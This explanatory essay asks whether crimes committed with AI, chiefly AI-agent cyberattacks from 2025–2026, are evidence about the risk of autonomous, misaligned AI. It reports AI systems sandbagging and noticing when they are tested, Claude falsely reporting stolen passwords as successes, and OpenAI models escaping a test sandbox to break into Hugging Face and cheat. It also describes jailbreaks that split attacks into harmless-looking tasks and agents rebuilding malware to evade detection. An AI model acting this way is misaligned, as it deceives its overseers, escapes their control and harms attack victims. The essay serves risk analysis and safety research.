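# AI misuse incidents as evidence about autonomous AI risk

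## What do misuse, misalignment, capability and propensity mean?

AI misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an artificial intelligence system. Criminals and governments have used AI systems to break into computer networks, defraud people and spread propaganda. AI safety researchers also study loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Misuse is a natural place to look for evidence about loss of control, because misuse has happened and a full loss of control has not. Using that evidence requires distinguishing the ability to do harm from the wish to do it. A locksmith can open almost any door in town but has no wish to rob anyone, while a burglar may want to rob a house but be unable to pick the lock. A householder has to fear a person with both the skill and the wish, and also a burglar who hires, tricks or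 threatens a locksmith.

### Who wants the harm

Misuse means harm that a person directed an AI system to cause, and the system may only be following instructions. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, so it can cause harm that no human wanted.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws the line in nearly the same place. It sorts the ways in which AI could severely harm humanity by which actor, if any, has bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) In misuse, the user is the developer's adversary, such as a hacker who gets a model to help him attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary, and it knowingly causes harm against the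 developer's intent. One of the paper's examples is a system that gives confident answers which stand up to human checking, although it has the information to know that they are wrong. The paper divides harm without an adversary into mistakes and structural risks. A system that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line, unaware that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single party at fault.

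Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very wide sense. Harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it lies inside the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, even if the system could never put that reason into words. A loan-screening program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, even though it has no plan to harm them. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody had told it where the user was.

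They worry most about a narrower case, which they call deceptive alignment. In this case, a system pursues a long-term goal that its developers do not want, has the information to recognise this, and deliberately takes power away from people to reach the goal. Their example is a coding system that earns a reward for each of its code changes that goes into use. The developers wanted good code, but the system learned to get changes accepted. It therefore takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look, and once it has wider permissions, it slips in a flaw that lets it deploy code without review. They thought flawed rewards were common and hard to avoid. They were least sure whether training would turn such flaws into harmful long-term goals, and rated that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In 2025 they had not yet observed it.

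Shah and colleagues stress that the groups overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle its own parameters out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Their definition of misuse covers only harm that the developer did not intend, so it would exclude hacking by a government that trained its own model for that purpose. Such hacking still counts as misuse in the wider sense given above, because a person directed the system to do harm.

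### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, can do when someone sets it up well and it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts philosophers' definition that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do, given the chance, without anyone telling it to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

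*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff, also separates capability from propensity. Under its advice, evaluators have to draw out a system's dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or skill at psychological manipulation. They then have to assess the system's propensity to use those capabilities to judge how likely they are to cause harm. The agenda described the science of measuring either as nascent. The newer edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps the distinction but calls assessing propensities "useful", where the 2025 edition had "necessary".

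A test of capability can't also serve as a test of propensity, because the two need opposite methods. To measure a capability, an evaluator tells the model to do the task, gives it as much help as possible and looks at its best results. A few clear successes are enough to show that the model has the capability. To measure a propensity, the evaluator leaves the choice open and counts how often the model takes the harmful option. If a model writes a working attack program on request, the evaluator learns that it can write one, but can't learn whether it would have done so unasked, because the model was asked.

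Failures are harder to interpret, since a model may fail because it lacks skill or because some tendency gets in the way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 500. The even chance is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), but a model that can do the arithmetic may still choose another option because it is too cautious or too reckless. The paper reports tests of four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to give opinions on subjects outside one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. Similarly, a model that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate may do badly on a test of persuasion, and an evaluator who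 saw only the score would underestimate its ability to persuade.

A model's propensities can also invalidate tests of its capabilities. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned model would have an incentive to hide its abilities from evaluators, a behaviour called sandbagging. Tests of propensity are less reliable when a model notices signs that it is being tested and behaves differently. The newer Singapore agenda cites the example of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

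*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that the phrase "dangerous capability" is misleading because it confuses an ability with a behaviour. On this view, writing malware is an ordinary skill applied to a bad end, most abilities are dangerous in some use, and a medical system can do harm because it has too little ability. The paper recommends that evaluators look instead for the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. The objection is stronger for misalignment, where nobody knows what those circumstances are, than for misuse. A criminal brings his own incentive and arranges the circumstances, so a developer most needs to measure the model's ability.

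Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the company's rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. It treats the risk from a model below every capability threshold as acceptable, whatever the model's propensities. Once a model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google considers the model's safeguards, the other models already available to the public and past incidents. For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, Google considers the model's propensities. At the lowest of these thresholds, it may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that serious harm would require.

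### Agents, scaffolding, elicitation and uplift

Most of the remaining terms describe what people build around a model. If someone wants to book a long weekend in Lisbon, a language model alone can only reply with text, such as a list of hotels. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using software tools and reacting to the results. It might search for flights, find that the cheapest has sold out, try the next morning, check the traveller's calendar and continue until it has a booking. The software that gives it a browser, a memory and a plan of work is its scaffolding. A human in the loop is a person who chooses, checks or approves steps while the system works, such as a traveller who approves the price before any money moves. *The Singapore Consensus* reserves the word "agent" for systems that act with little or no human oversight. The broader definition used here is more useful for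 crimes, because the amount of oversight is one of the things to find out.

Now suppose the agent fails at first because it loses track of the dates. Its developer gives it a notepad and clearer instructions, lets it try again, and it books the trip. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and it can reverse a judgment about what the model is capable of. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with changes that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. They also concede that further improvement through elicitation is always possible. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore holds only for the amount of elicitation people have tried.

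Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. To measure it for the Lisbon trip, researchers could give the agent to some travellers, leave others with ordinary websites, and compare the time they took and the prices they paid. A first-time traveller would probably gain much more than someone who has booked hundreds of trips, so uplift depends on the kind of user. This comparison would not reveal the agent's propensities. The agent may tend to pick non-refundable fares or to pay without asking, and the traveller cannot infer either habit from its ability to pay.

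A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues list four forms: multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by a human, practical tasks for an agent, and trials of uplift with human participants. All four use stand-ins for the harmful act. For example, it would be unethical to test whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a biological weapon, so evaluators may test whether the chatbot can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

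Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it learned to refuse. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can remove its safeguards. A rogue deployment consists of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. A threat-intelligence report is a company's published account of attackers it has found and what they did, and the company decides what to include.

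### What a misaligned system would need

A harmful aim does little damage without the capability to carry it out. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, loss of control requires a system to have both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. *The Singapore Consensus* lists the capabilities that could undermine human control: independent planning and action, evasion of oversight, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing power, cyberattack, and AI research and development.

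A misaligned system would need five things to do great harm. The first is access to computers, because it runs on machines that someone else owns and can switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names a related ability, autonomous replication, by which a system creates or maintains copies of itself. The second is money, to rent more machines and buy what it could not steal. The third is influence over people, through honest persuasion or deception, because much of the world's work still depends on them. The fourth is the ability to injure people, through weapons or damage to things their lives depend on. This is the only one of the five missing from the Singapore agenda's list of control-undermining abilities. The agenda treats knowledge of weapons as a separate dangerous capability, which is reasonable because a system could escape control without hurting anyone. The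 fifth is the ability to keep people from stopping it, by hiding what it does, disabling the software that monitors it or surviving an attempt to shut it down.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level. It also sets aside a passive route, in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose control. A system might need few of the five in that case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated July 2026, judged that current capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, but that evidence for each of the abilities on its list was growing.

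Criminals and hostile states also want nearly everything on the list, except AI research, which is of little use to a fraudster. Their crimes can therefore reveal little about AI research, but they could supply evidence that researchers lack about the rest of the list. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on capabilities and propensities as scattered and unevenly evaluated, with many tests that report scores without connecting them to loss of control. Shah and colleagues already reason from misuse to misalignment when they argue that a model too weak at hacking to do harm when skilled people use it probably could not do harm alone either. It is harder to say what a criminal's success in using an AI system for one of these things shows about an AI system that acts alone.

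## How could a crime committed with AI be evidence about AI acting alone?

Suppose a criminal who wants patients' records directs an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, and it succeeds. The aim was the criminal's, but the break-in is still evidence about what an AI system with unwanted aims of its own could do. This argument has five steps, and any of them can fail.

1. The agent broke into the network while a person directed it. Even this may be false. The company that reports the attack may overstate the agent's part in it, and an agent can report a success it never had.
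2. So the agent can break into networks like this one. But a capability means reliable success, and one break-in may be luck. A criminal can try a thousand hospitals and ignore the 999 that kept him out. A system acting against its developer may get a single attempt, because the developer can shut it down after the first failure.
3. The ability is the agent's and not the criminal's. If he picked the hospital, found the badly protected server and corrected the agent whenever it got stuck, the break-in mostly shows how good a burglar he is.
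4. Training has not removed the ability. If the criminal got round the model's refusals with a jailbreak, the model had the ability all along. But the developer may have erased the skill itself from its newer models. Or the criminal may have downloaded an open-weight model and taught it to hack, in which case only his copy has the skill.
5. A misaligned model could use the ability without anyone asking. It might not manage this if it depended on the criminal's scaffolding, or if it worked well only when someone handed it one task at a time.

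A person who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five steps, given the steps before it, should be only about 33 per cent sure of the conclusion. Even if the argument works, it shows only that a misaligned model would be able to break into a hospital's network, not that any model is misaligned or that a misaligned one would try to.

This conclusion is narrow, but it is hard to reach in other ways. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. A crime committed with the system can reveal such a capability.

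### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to the models that AI companies run internally, often before release. It takes the scheme from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Means are the technical ability to cause the harm, including covertly. Motive is an inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the model's permissions and the monitoring around it. In this scheme, harm requires all three.

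They apply the questions both to a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and to an employee who misuses a model. The table shows some of the evidence they want developers to report about the model, next to what the hospital break-in would add.

| | Evidence that Delaney and colleagues ask for | What the break-in adds |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on hard tests, skill at hacking and persuasion, ability to tell a test from real use, ability to hide reasoning | Good evidence of hacking skill |
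| Motive | Tests that give the model a seemingly unwatched chance to misbehave, cheating for rewards, studies of the model's internal workings, logs of unauthorised acts | Almost nothing, because the criminal supplied the aim |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions inside the company, monitoring, security tests | Little, because the criminal gave the agent its access, outside the company |

The break-in would be evidence of the agent's motive only if the logs showed it doing things the criminal had not asked for and did not want. Those actions would be misbehaviour by the agent, whatever the crime. Delaney and colleagues want developers to set a deliberately low bar for reporting such episodes. They also count severe misalignment in one company's model as evidence for every other company, because it shows how hard alignment is in general.

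The break-in is also only partial evidence about means. The agent got past the hospital's defenders, but a misaligned model inside an AI company would have to get past the company's own staff, who can read its logs and often its reasoning. Companies can publish threat-intelligence reports only on attacks they have caught, so these reports can't show how well a model hides from its developer.

A crime also tends to show one ability at a time. Experts disagree about which abilities loss of control would require and, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), about which smaller skills make up each ability. Tests that set a threshold for each ability usually miss the danger of a combination, such as moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for eight properties that researchers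 link to loss of control, and gives persuasion and autonomous replication as examples that also matter to misuse. Others, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal that training instilled by accident, play no part in an ordinary crime.

Misuse evidence is still useful for judging a company's safety claims. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability to fail first, because models keep improving. A well-documented crime can show that one of these arguments has already failed. In the long run, they expect arguments about the model's motives to matter most, since a capable and widely used model will have both means and opportunity. Misuse provides less evidence about motive than about means or opportunity.

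### How far one incident should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

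The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain model can break into a typical hospital network without human help. Then the model's developer reports that a criminal used it to break into a hospital network and that the model did nearly all the work. The observer thinks such a report had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the model has this ability and a 6 per cent chance if it doesn't, because the developer might have overstated the model's share of the work. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 6, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the observer's belief rises to about 71 per cent.

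The same report barely affects a different claim, that the model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Suppose the observer initially gives this claim a 1 per cent probability. Criminals would use a capable model whether or not it had a secret goal, so the report is about equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability stays near 1 per cent.

Suppose the same developer publishes a second report, about the same model and another hospital. The observer can't multiply the odds by 10 again, because the doubt behind the 6 per cent applies to both reports. Say the 6 per cent comes from a 10 per cent chance that this developer habitually overstates what its model does, in which case it would publish such a report 60 per cent of the time even with a weak model. An accurate developer with a weak model would publish none. After one report, either the model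 is capable or the developer exaggerates. The next report is equally likely in both cases, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the observer stays at 71 per cent even after a hundred reports.

A different kind of report would help, such as complete logs, published by the hospital's own investigators, that show a criminal with no hacking skill typing a single sentence. If such logs are ten times likelier with a capable model than with an exaggerating developer, the odds that the model is capable rise to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. Real doubts are not this simple, so the later reports would still change the observer's mind slightly. A hundred of them would also be good evidence of how common such crimes are.

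The calculation also shows why strong evidence of means has a limited effect on the overall danger. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a secret goal and a 10 per cent chance that it has an unwatched opportunity, and treats both as independent of the model's skill. The first report more than triples the chance that the model has all three, from 0.02 per cent to 0.07 per cent, but that is still below one in a thousand.

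### Does the evidence transfer?

A crime committed with AI may be evidence about AI acting alone because an ability works the same way whoever directs it. A program that breaks into a hospital's server would work for a criminal or a misaligned model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents both dangers with the same variables for a system's capability, autonomy and external access, and has separate variables for the degree of misalignment and the severity of human misuse. A crime that raises the estimate of capability therefore raises it for both dangers. However, the paper assigns no numbers and cautions that different routes to harm need not involve the same combination of properties.

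Instrumental convergence, a well-known argument about motive, strengthens this case. It is the claim that a capable system would have a reason to seek power and resources because they help with almost any final goal. If so, a misaligned system would want much of what criminals want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the claim for AGI against two objections.

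One objection to the argument that advanced AI would seek extreme power is that such power rarely serves a goal better than moderate power, and seizing it has drawbacks. Proponents answer that the drawbacks would be small for a far superior system, and that some goals have no limit in time or space. "Maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight", can always use more resources. Another objection is that a trained system may follow a bundle of habits rather than one overall goal. Proponents reply that AGI would be able to plan, and that training selects even habits for their usefulness, so the habits could include seeking power. They call the argument credible but not established. Even a thousand AI-assisted hospital break-ins would not help to establish it, because criminals chose the goal each time.

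The opposite view is that a crime with a human behind it has no bearing on misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not hold this view, but their work provides the best premise for it: a person who wants to use a very powerful AI to cause a catastrophe needs it to follow his plans reliably, so it must be aligned with him at least to some degree. On this view, a successful crime is a sign that the AI obeyed its user, and it reveals nothing about any goals of the AI's own. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that follows people's wishes better also follows bad people's wishes better. If they are right, AI crime could increase while misalignment decreased, so the number of crimes would be a poor guide to misalignment.

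This view is mostly right about the agent's motives but wrong about its abilities, because an agent that hacks on a criminal's orders still has the skill to hack. The view also goes slightly too far on motive, since an agent that obeys a criminal has usually done something its developer trained it to refuse. That is weak evidence that developers can't reliably instil the behaviour they want, which is a main reason to worry about misalignment. The evidence is weak because developers also train models to help users, and a jailbreak sets that training against the training to refuse.

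A third position is that the evidence transfers in part. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a sceptical version of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They separate capability from power, which is roughly the ability to change things in the world. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this does not seem especially hard.

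On this account, the hospital's attacker got skill from the agent, but his power came from elsewhere. He supplied the accounts, the money and a computer to run the agent on, and he had no wish to switch it off. An AI system acting alone would have to acquire those resources itself while people tried to stop it.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an article published by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a way to judge how much a crime committed with AI shows about AI acting alone. Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an actor's resources to a ladder. A state or a criminal gang already has part of the ladder, in the form of money, expertise, materials or a trusted audience, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. For instance, a model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply the centrifuges. Musheno applies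 the comparison mainly to human actors. To apply it to an AI system acting alone, one removes every rung the criminal brought and sees what is left. Almost nothing is left for a nuclear weapon, but a good deal may be left for a cyberattack, because the whole operation happens online. Musheno thinks models can already climb most or all of the ladder themselves in some fields.

He cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. The escape counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that control is fairly easy. But it fits their broader claim that the limits on AI lie outside the system, since the barrier that failed was one people had built badly.

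Partial transfer is the most defensible of these positions. On this view, a crime committed with AI is evidence of the AI's skill, but the more the human contributed, the less the result shows about what AI could do alone. The result is most informative when the crime happened entirely online with little human help.

### Does greater capability make misalignment likelier?

The Bayesian example treated a model's skill and its goals as independent. If more capable models are also more likely to be misaligned, then evidence of skill is indirect evidence of motive, and misuse would bear on both. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a blog post from an AI safety research group, argues that they are. It gives three reasons why the risk grows with capability:

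- Severe misalignment itself becomes more likely. The post means something close to deceptive alignment, which the developers neither detect nor train out. The main cause it gives is opaque reasoning, which is thinking that a model does without writing it out in readable form. It also expects future gains in capability to come increasingly from methods that encourage misalignment, such as training on long tasks with rewards.
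- Companies will use more capable models more widely, give them more access and check their work less, because that will be productive.
- More capable models can do more with a given chance, whether by quietly sabotaging safety research, escaping the company's control or, at the extreme, taking power from people.

Misuse evidence bears most directly on the last of these, means. It bears only slightly on access, because company policy determines what models are allowed to do. Few people doubted that some users would let an agent act freely, so a criminal who does so adds little evidence.

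Evidence of skill would also be evidence of motive if more skilled models were more likely to be misaligned. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the observer gives a secret goal a 5 per cent chance in a model that can break into hospitals alone and a 1 per cent chance in a weaker model. Before the first report, when the observer was 20 per cent sure that the model had the skill, the overall chance of a secret goal was 1.8 per cent. After the report it is 3.9 per cent. The report contains nothing about the model's goals, yet it roughly doubles the estimate of misalignment, entirely because the observer assumed that skill and misalignment go together.

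Redwood Research gives reasons for this assumption, but they connect misalignment to opaque reasoning, not to hacking. If an agent wrote out every step of its attack in plain language, the attack would show little about how well the agent reasons in private. The post says that even the relation between a model's opaque and readable reasoning is not obvious. Developers can also test opaque reasoning directly. The post discusses such tests, called trustedness evaluations, which developers can use to judge from a model's abilities whether severe misalignment is plausible. A crime is less direct evidence than these tests, but it is more useful to outsiders, who may not have access to them.

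The post's estimates of overall risk are its author's guesses and are not based on misuse cases. They assume that a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. In that case, models that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5 per cent for a tenfold speed-up, and 25 per cent for models just able to automate the research fully. The author expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, though this is less likely if models keep reasoning in readable text. If that order is right, models could become misaligned while the crimes people commit with them still look unimpressive.

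## How much of recent cyberattacks did AI carry out?

An intrusion into a computer network is a chain of jobs, and a claim that AI "carried out" an attack can refer to one of them or to nearly all. For the criminal who wants a hospital's patient records, the jobs are roughly these:

- Choosing: he decides on the hospital and on what he wants from it.
- Preparation: he gets the tools, accounts and servers he will attack from.
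- Reconnaissance: he finds out which of the hospital's computers face the internet and what software they run.
- Finding a way in: he looks for a flaw in that software, or for a password that works. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day.
- Exploitation: he uses the flaw or the password to run commands on a hospital machine.
- Spreading: he collects more passwords there and moves to other machines, until he reaches the one with the records.
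- Persistence: he leaves himself a way back, such as a hidden account.
- Theft: he copies the records out, often after sorting through far more data than he needs.
- Cashing in: he sells the records or threatens to publish them.

Ordinary programs have automated parts of cyberattacks for decades. A scanner can check a million addresses overnight without AI, so unattended operation does not show that a model was making choices. An AI agent can also decide what to try next when an attempt fails.

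### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group that it tracks as GTG-1002 and believes is Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

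The group built its own scaffolding around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scaffolding broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and sent them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

A person typed in each target. Claude then did reconnaissance on several targets at once, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then stopped and wrote a report. Once a person had approved the attack, Claude launched it, gathered passwords inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Claude searched the databases it reached, sorted the contents by their intelligence value, and waited for a person to approve what to take. Anthropic thinks the group later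 passed its access on to other teams.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. It inferred these figures from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second, which is too fast for a person to type or approve each one. Claude also took in a large amount of stolen data and wrote comparatively little text. Anthropic's analysts saw this as a sign that it was sorting the data itself, because it would have written longer replies if it had been explaining the data to a person.

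These clues are good evidence that nobody approved every action, but much weaker evidence for a particular percentage, and Anthropic gives no formula. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack on it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. The operator did at most about 14 per cent of that work by time (ten minutes against one hour) and possibly less than 1 per cent (two minutes against four hours). The human share of requests would be close to zero. But if one counts only the decisions to attack, to enter the most sensitive systems and to steal, people made nearly all of them. The word "tactical" also excludes building the scaffolding, which the group did itself.

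According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a briefing for the US Congress, some researchers question whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Outsiders cannot easily settle either point, because Anthropic named no victims and released none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would help other investigators find the same group in their own records. Anthropic's claim about the campaign's success is modest, but its summary describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the human approvals the company lists at each major escalation.

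Claude also reported false successes, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking done by hand, such as trying a password, does not appear in Claude's usage data, so humans may have done a larger share of the work than Anthropic could see.

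In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score, 100, although the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out because an agent strung ordinary techniques together. That skill is more relevant to what an AI system could do by itself than the techniques are, since anyone can download them.

### What ran unattended in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary crime. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases show what people did with weaker ones.

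GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a previously reported hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone makers. AI took part at every stage from reconnaissance to theft. The most novel work it did unattended was preparing for attacks. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until nothing detected it, then put the new version in place for the next attack. Other agents researched and registered web addresses for phishing emails, and people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

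Inside the victims' networks, the group directed Claude more closely. Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine under the operators' direction, and a person made each targeting decision. This partly manual operation did some of the worst damage in the collection. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from one North African government authority.

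GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, set up AI agents to search for zero-days in security products and network equipment. Two of its members were undergraduates. The agents took the software apart, proposed a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on a copy in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. One such loop produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days in a month, and it kept running while its operators were away. The group confirmed several flaws in one major security product in its laboratory.

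The same group ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, such as US military contract postings. These agents also worked without human involvement, but most of what they gathered was public, so this is little evidence that they could break into systems. The operators did more of the work themselves during intrusions, and they focused that work on victims inside China. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took personal data from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency.

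The third group, GTG-50014, is a loose set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. An ordinary scanning program did the searching, so this operation, though huge and unattended, shows little about what a model can do alone. The break-ins are better evidence, because an operator would give Claude a working credential and a general goal, and Claude would study the network, write and run programs, and repeat until it had the data. According to Anthropic, the operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing from.

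One affiliate broke into a software company and through it reached the data of about 200 customers. In about 34 hours, the attack also yielded more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still ran the extortion, and they began some of the break-ins by tricking employees by phone or email. The affiliates also used AI accounts stolen from their victims to carry out further attacks.

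In several of these operations, a machine could check the results of the unattended work, such as whether a security product detected a program, whether an attack on a laboratory copy of a router worked, or whether a stolen key opened an account. An agent that can repeat such tests can be wrong most of the time and still make progress, because each failure takes little effort and is easy to detect. These checks may also explain how the groups worked around the invented findings that had troubled GTG-1002. There is no such test for whether a file is worth stealing or how much a victim will pay.

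Anthropic places the cases along a range. At one end, people used Claude as an engineering assistant to write malware. GTG-20006's intrusions fall further along. At the far end, ShinyHunters affiliates used groups of agents to attack several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic puts two other actors at that end: a French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted, and a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in search of an unreleased Claude model but never reached it.

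Anthropic gives two cautions about this range. First, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, especially which targets to attack, how to profit and whether the results were any good. Second, an attack can do serious harm without being autonomous, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The number of autonomous attacks would therefore be a poor measure of the damage AI has done, and looking only at the most damaging attacks would give a poor idea of what agents can do alone.

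### The Cairn attacks

Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Researchers outside the AI companies got a more direct view in the autumn of 2026, because several attackers using a free program called Cairn left their control panels open to the internet. Cairn's author describes it as a general problem-solving engine that was never meant for hacking. Anyone who found an open panel could read the operator's instructions and follow the agents' work, so they didn't have to use the speed of requests to infer how much of the work humans did.

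Cairn runs a simple loop, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). A model reviews the facts it has confirmed so far, picks one action, carries it out and adds the result to the facts. The loop continues until the model judges that it has reached the goal, the model runs out of options or the operator stops it.

Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an operator that Amazon's security team followed and links to China. From 8 September 2026, the operator used Cairn to attack universities in East Asia, giving it a list of internet addresses and the goal of gaining the ability to run commands. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking a badly protected database server without success. They then collected about 80 real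 usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. Over six hours they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, but none worked.

Eventually the agents found a zero-day in a medical imaging program on the university's network. They went from studying the program to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes, and in a later session used the same flaw to take full control of the server. Amazon saw the operator step in for one session, to connect the agents to a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. At the first university, the agents did everything from reconnaissance to exploitation without being told what to try next, even through nearly a day of dead ends.

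The largest campaign came from another Chinese-speaking operator. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it while scanning the web for exposed Cairn panels, and Reuters made it public on 19 October 2026 in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Starting on 25 September, the operator directed agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the kinds of attack to prefer. In about three weeks, the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of work on each.

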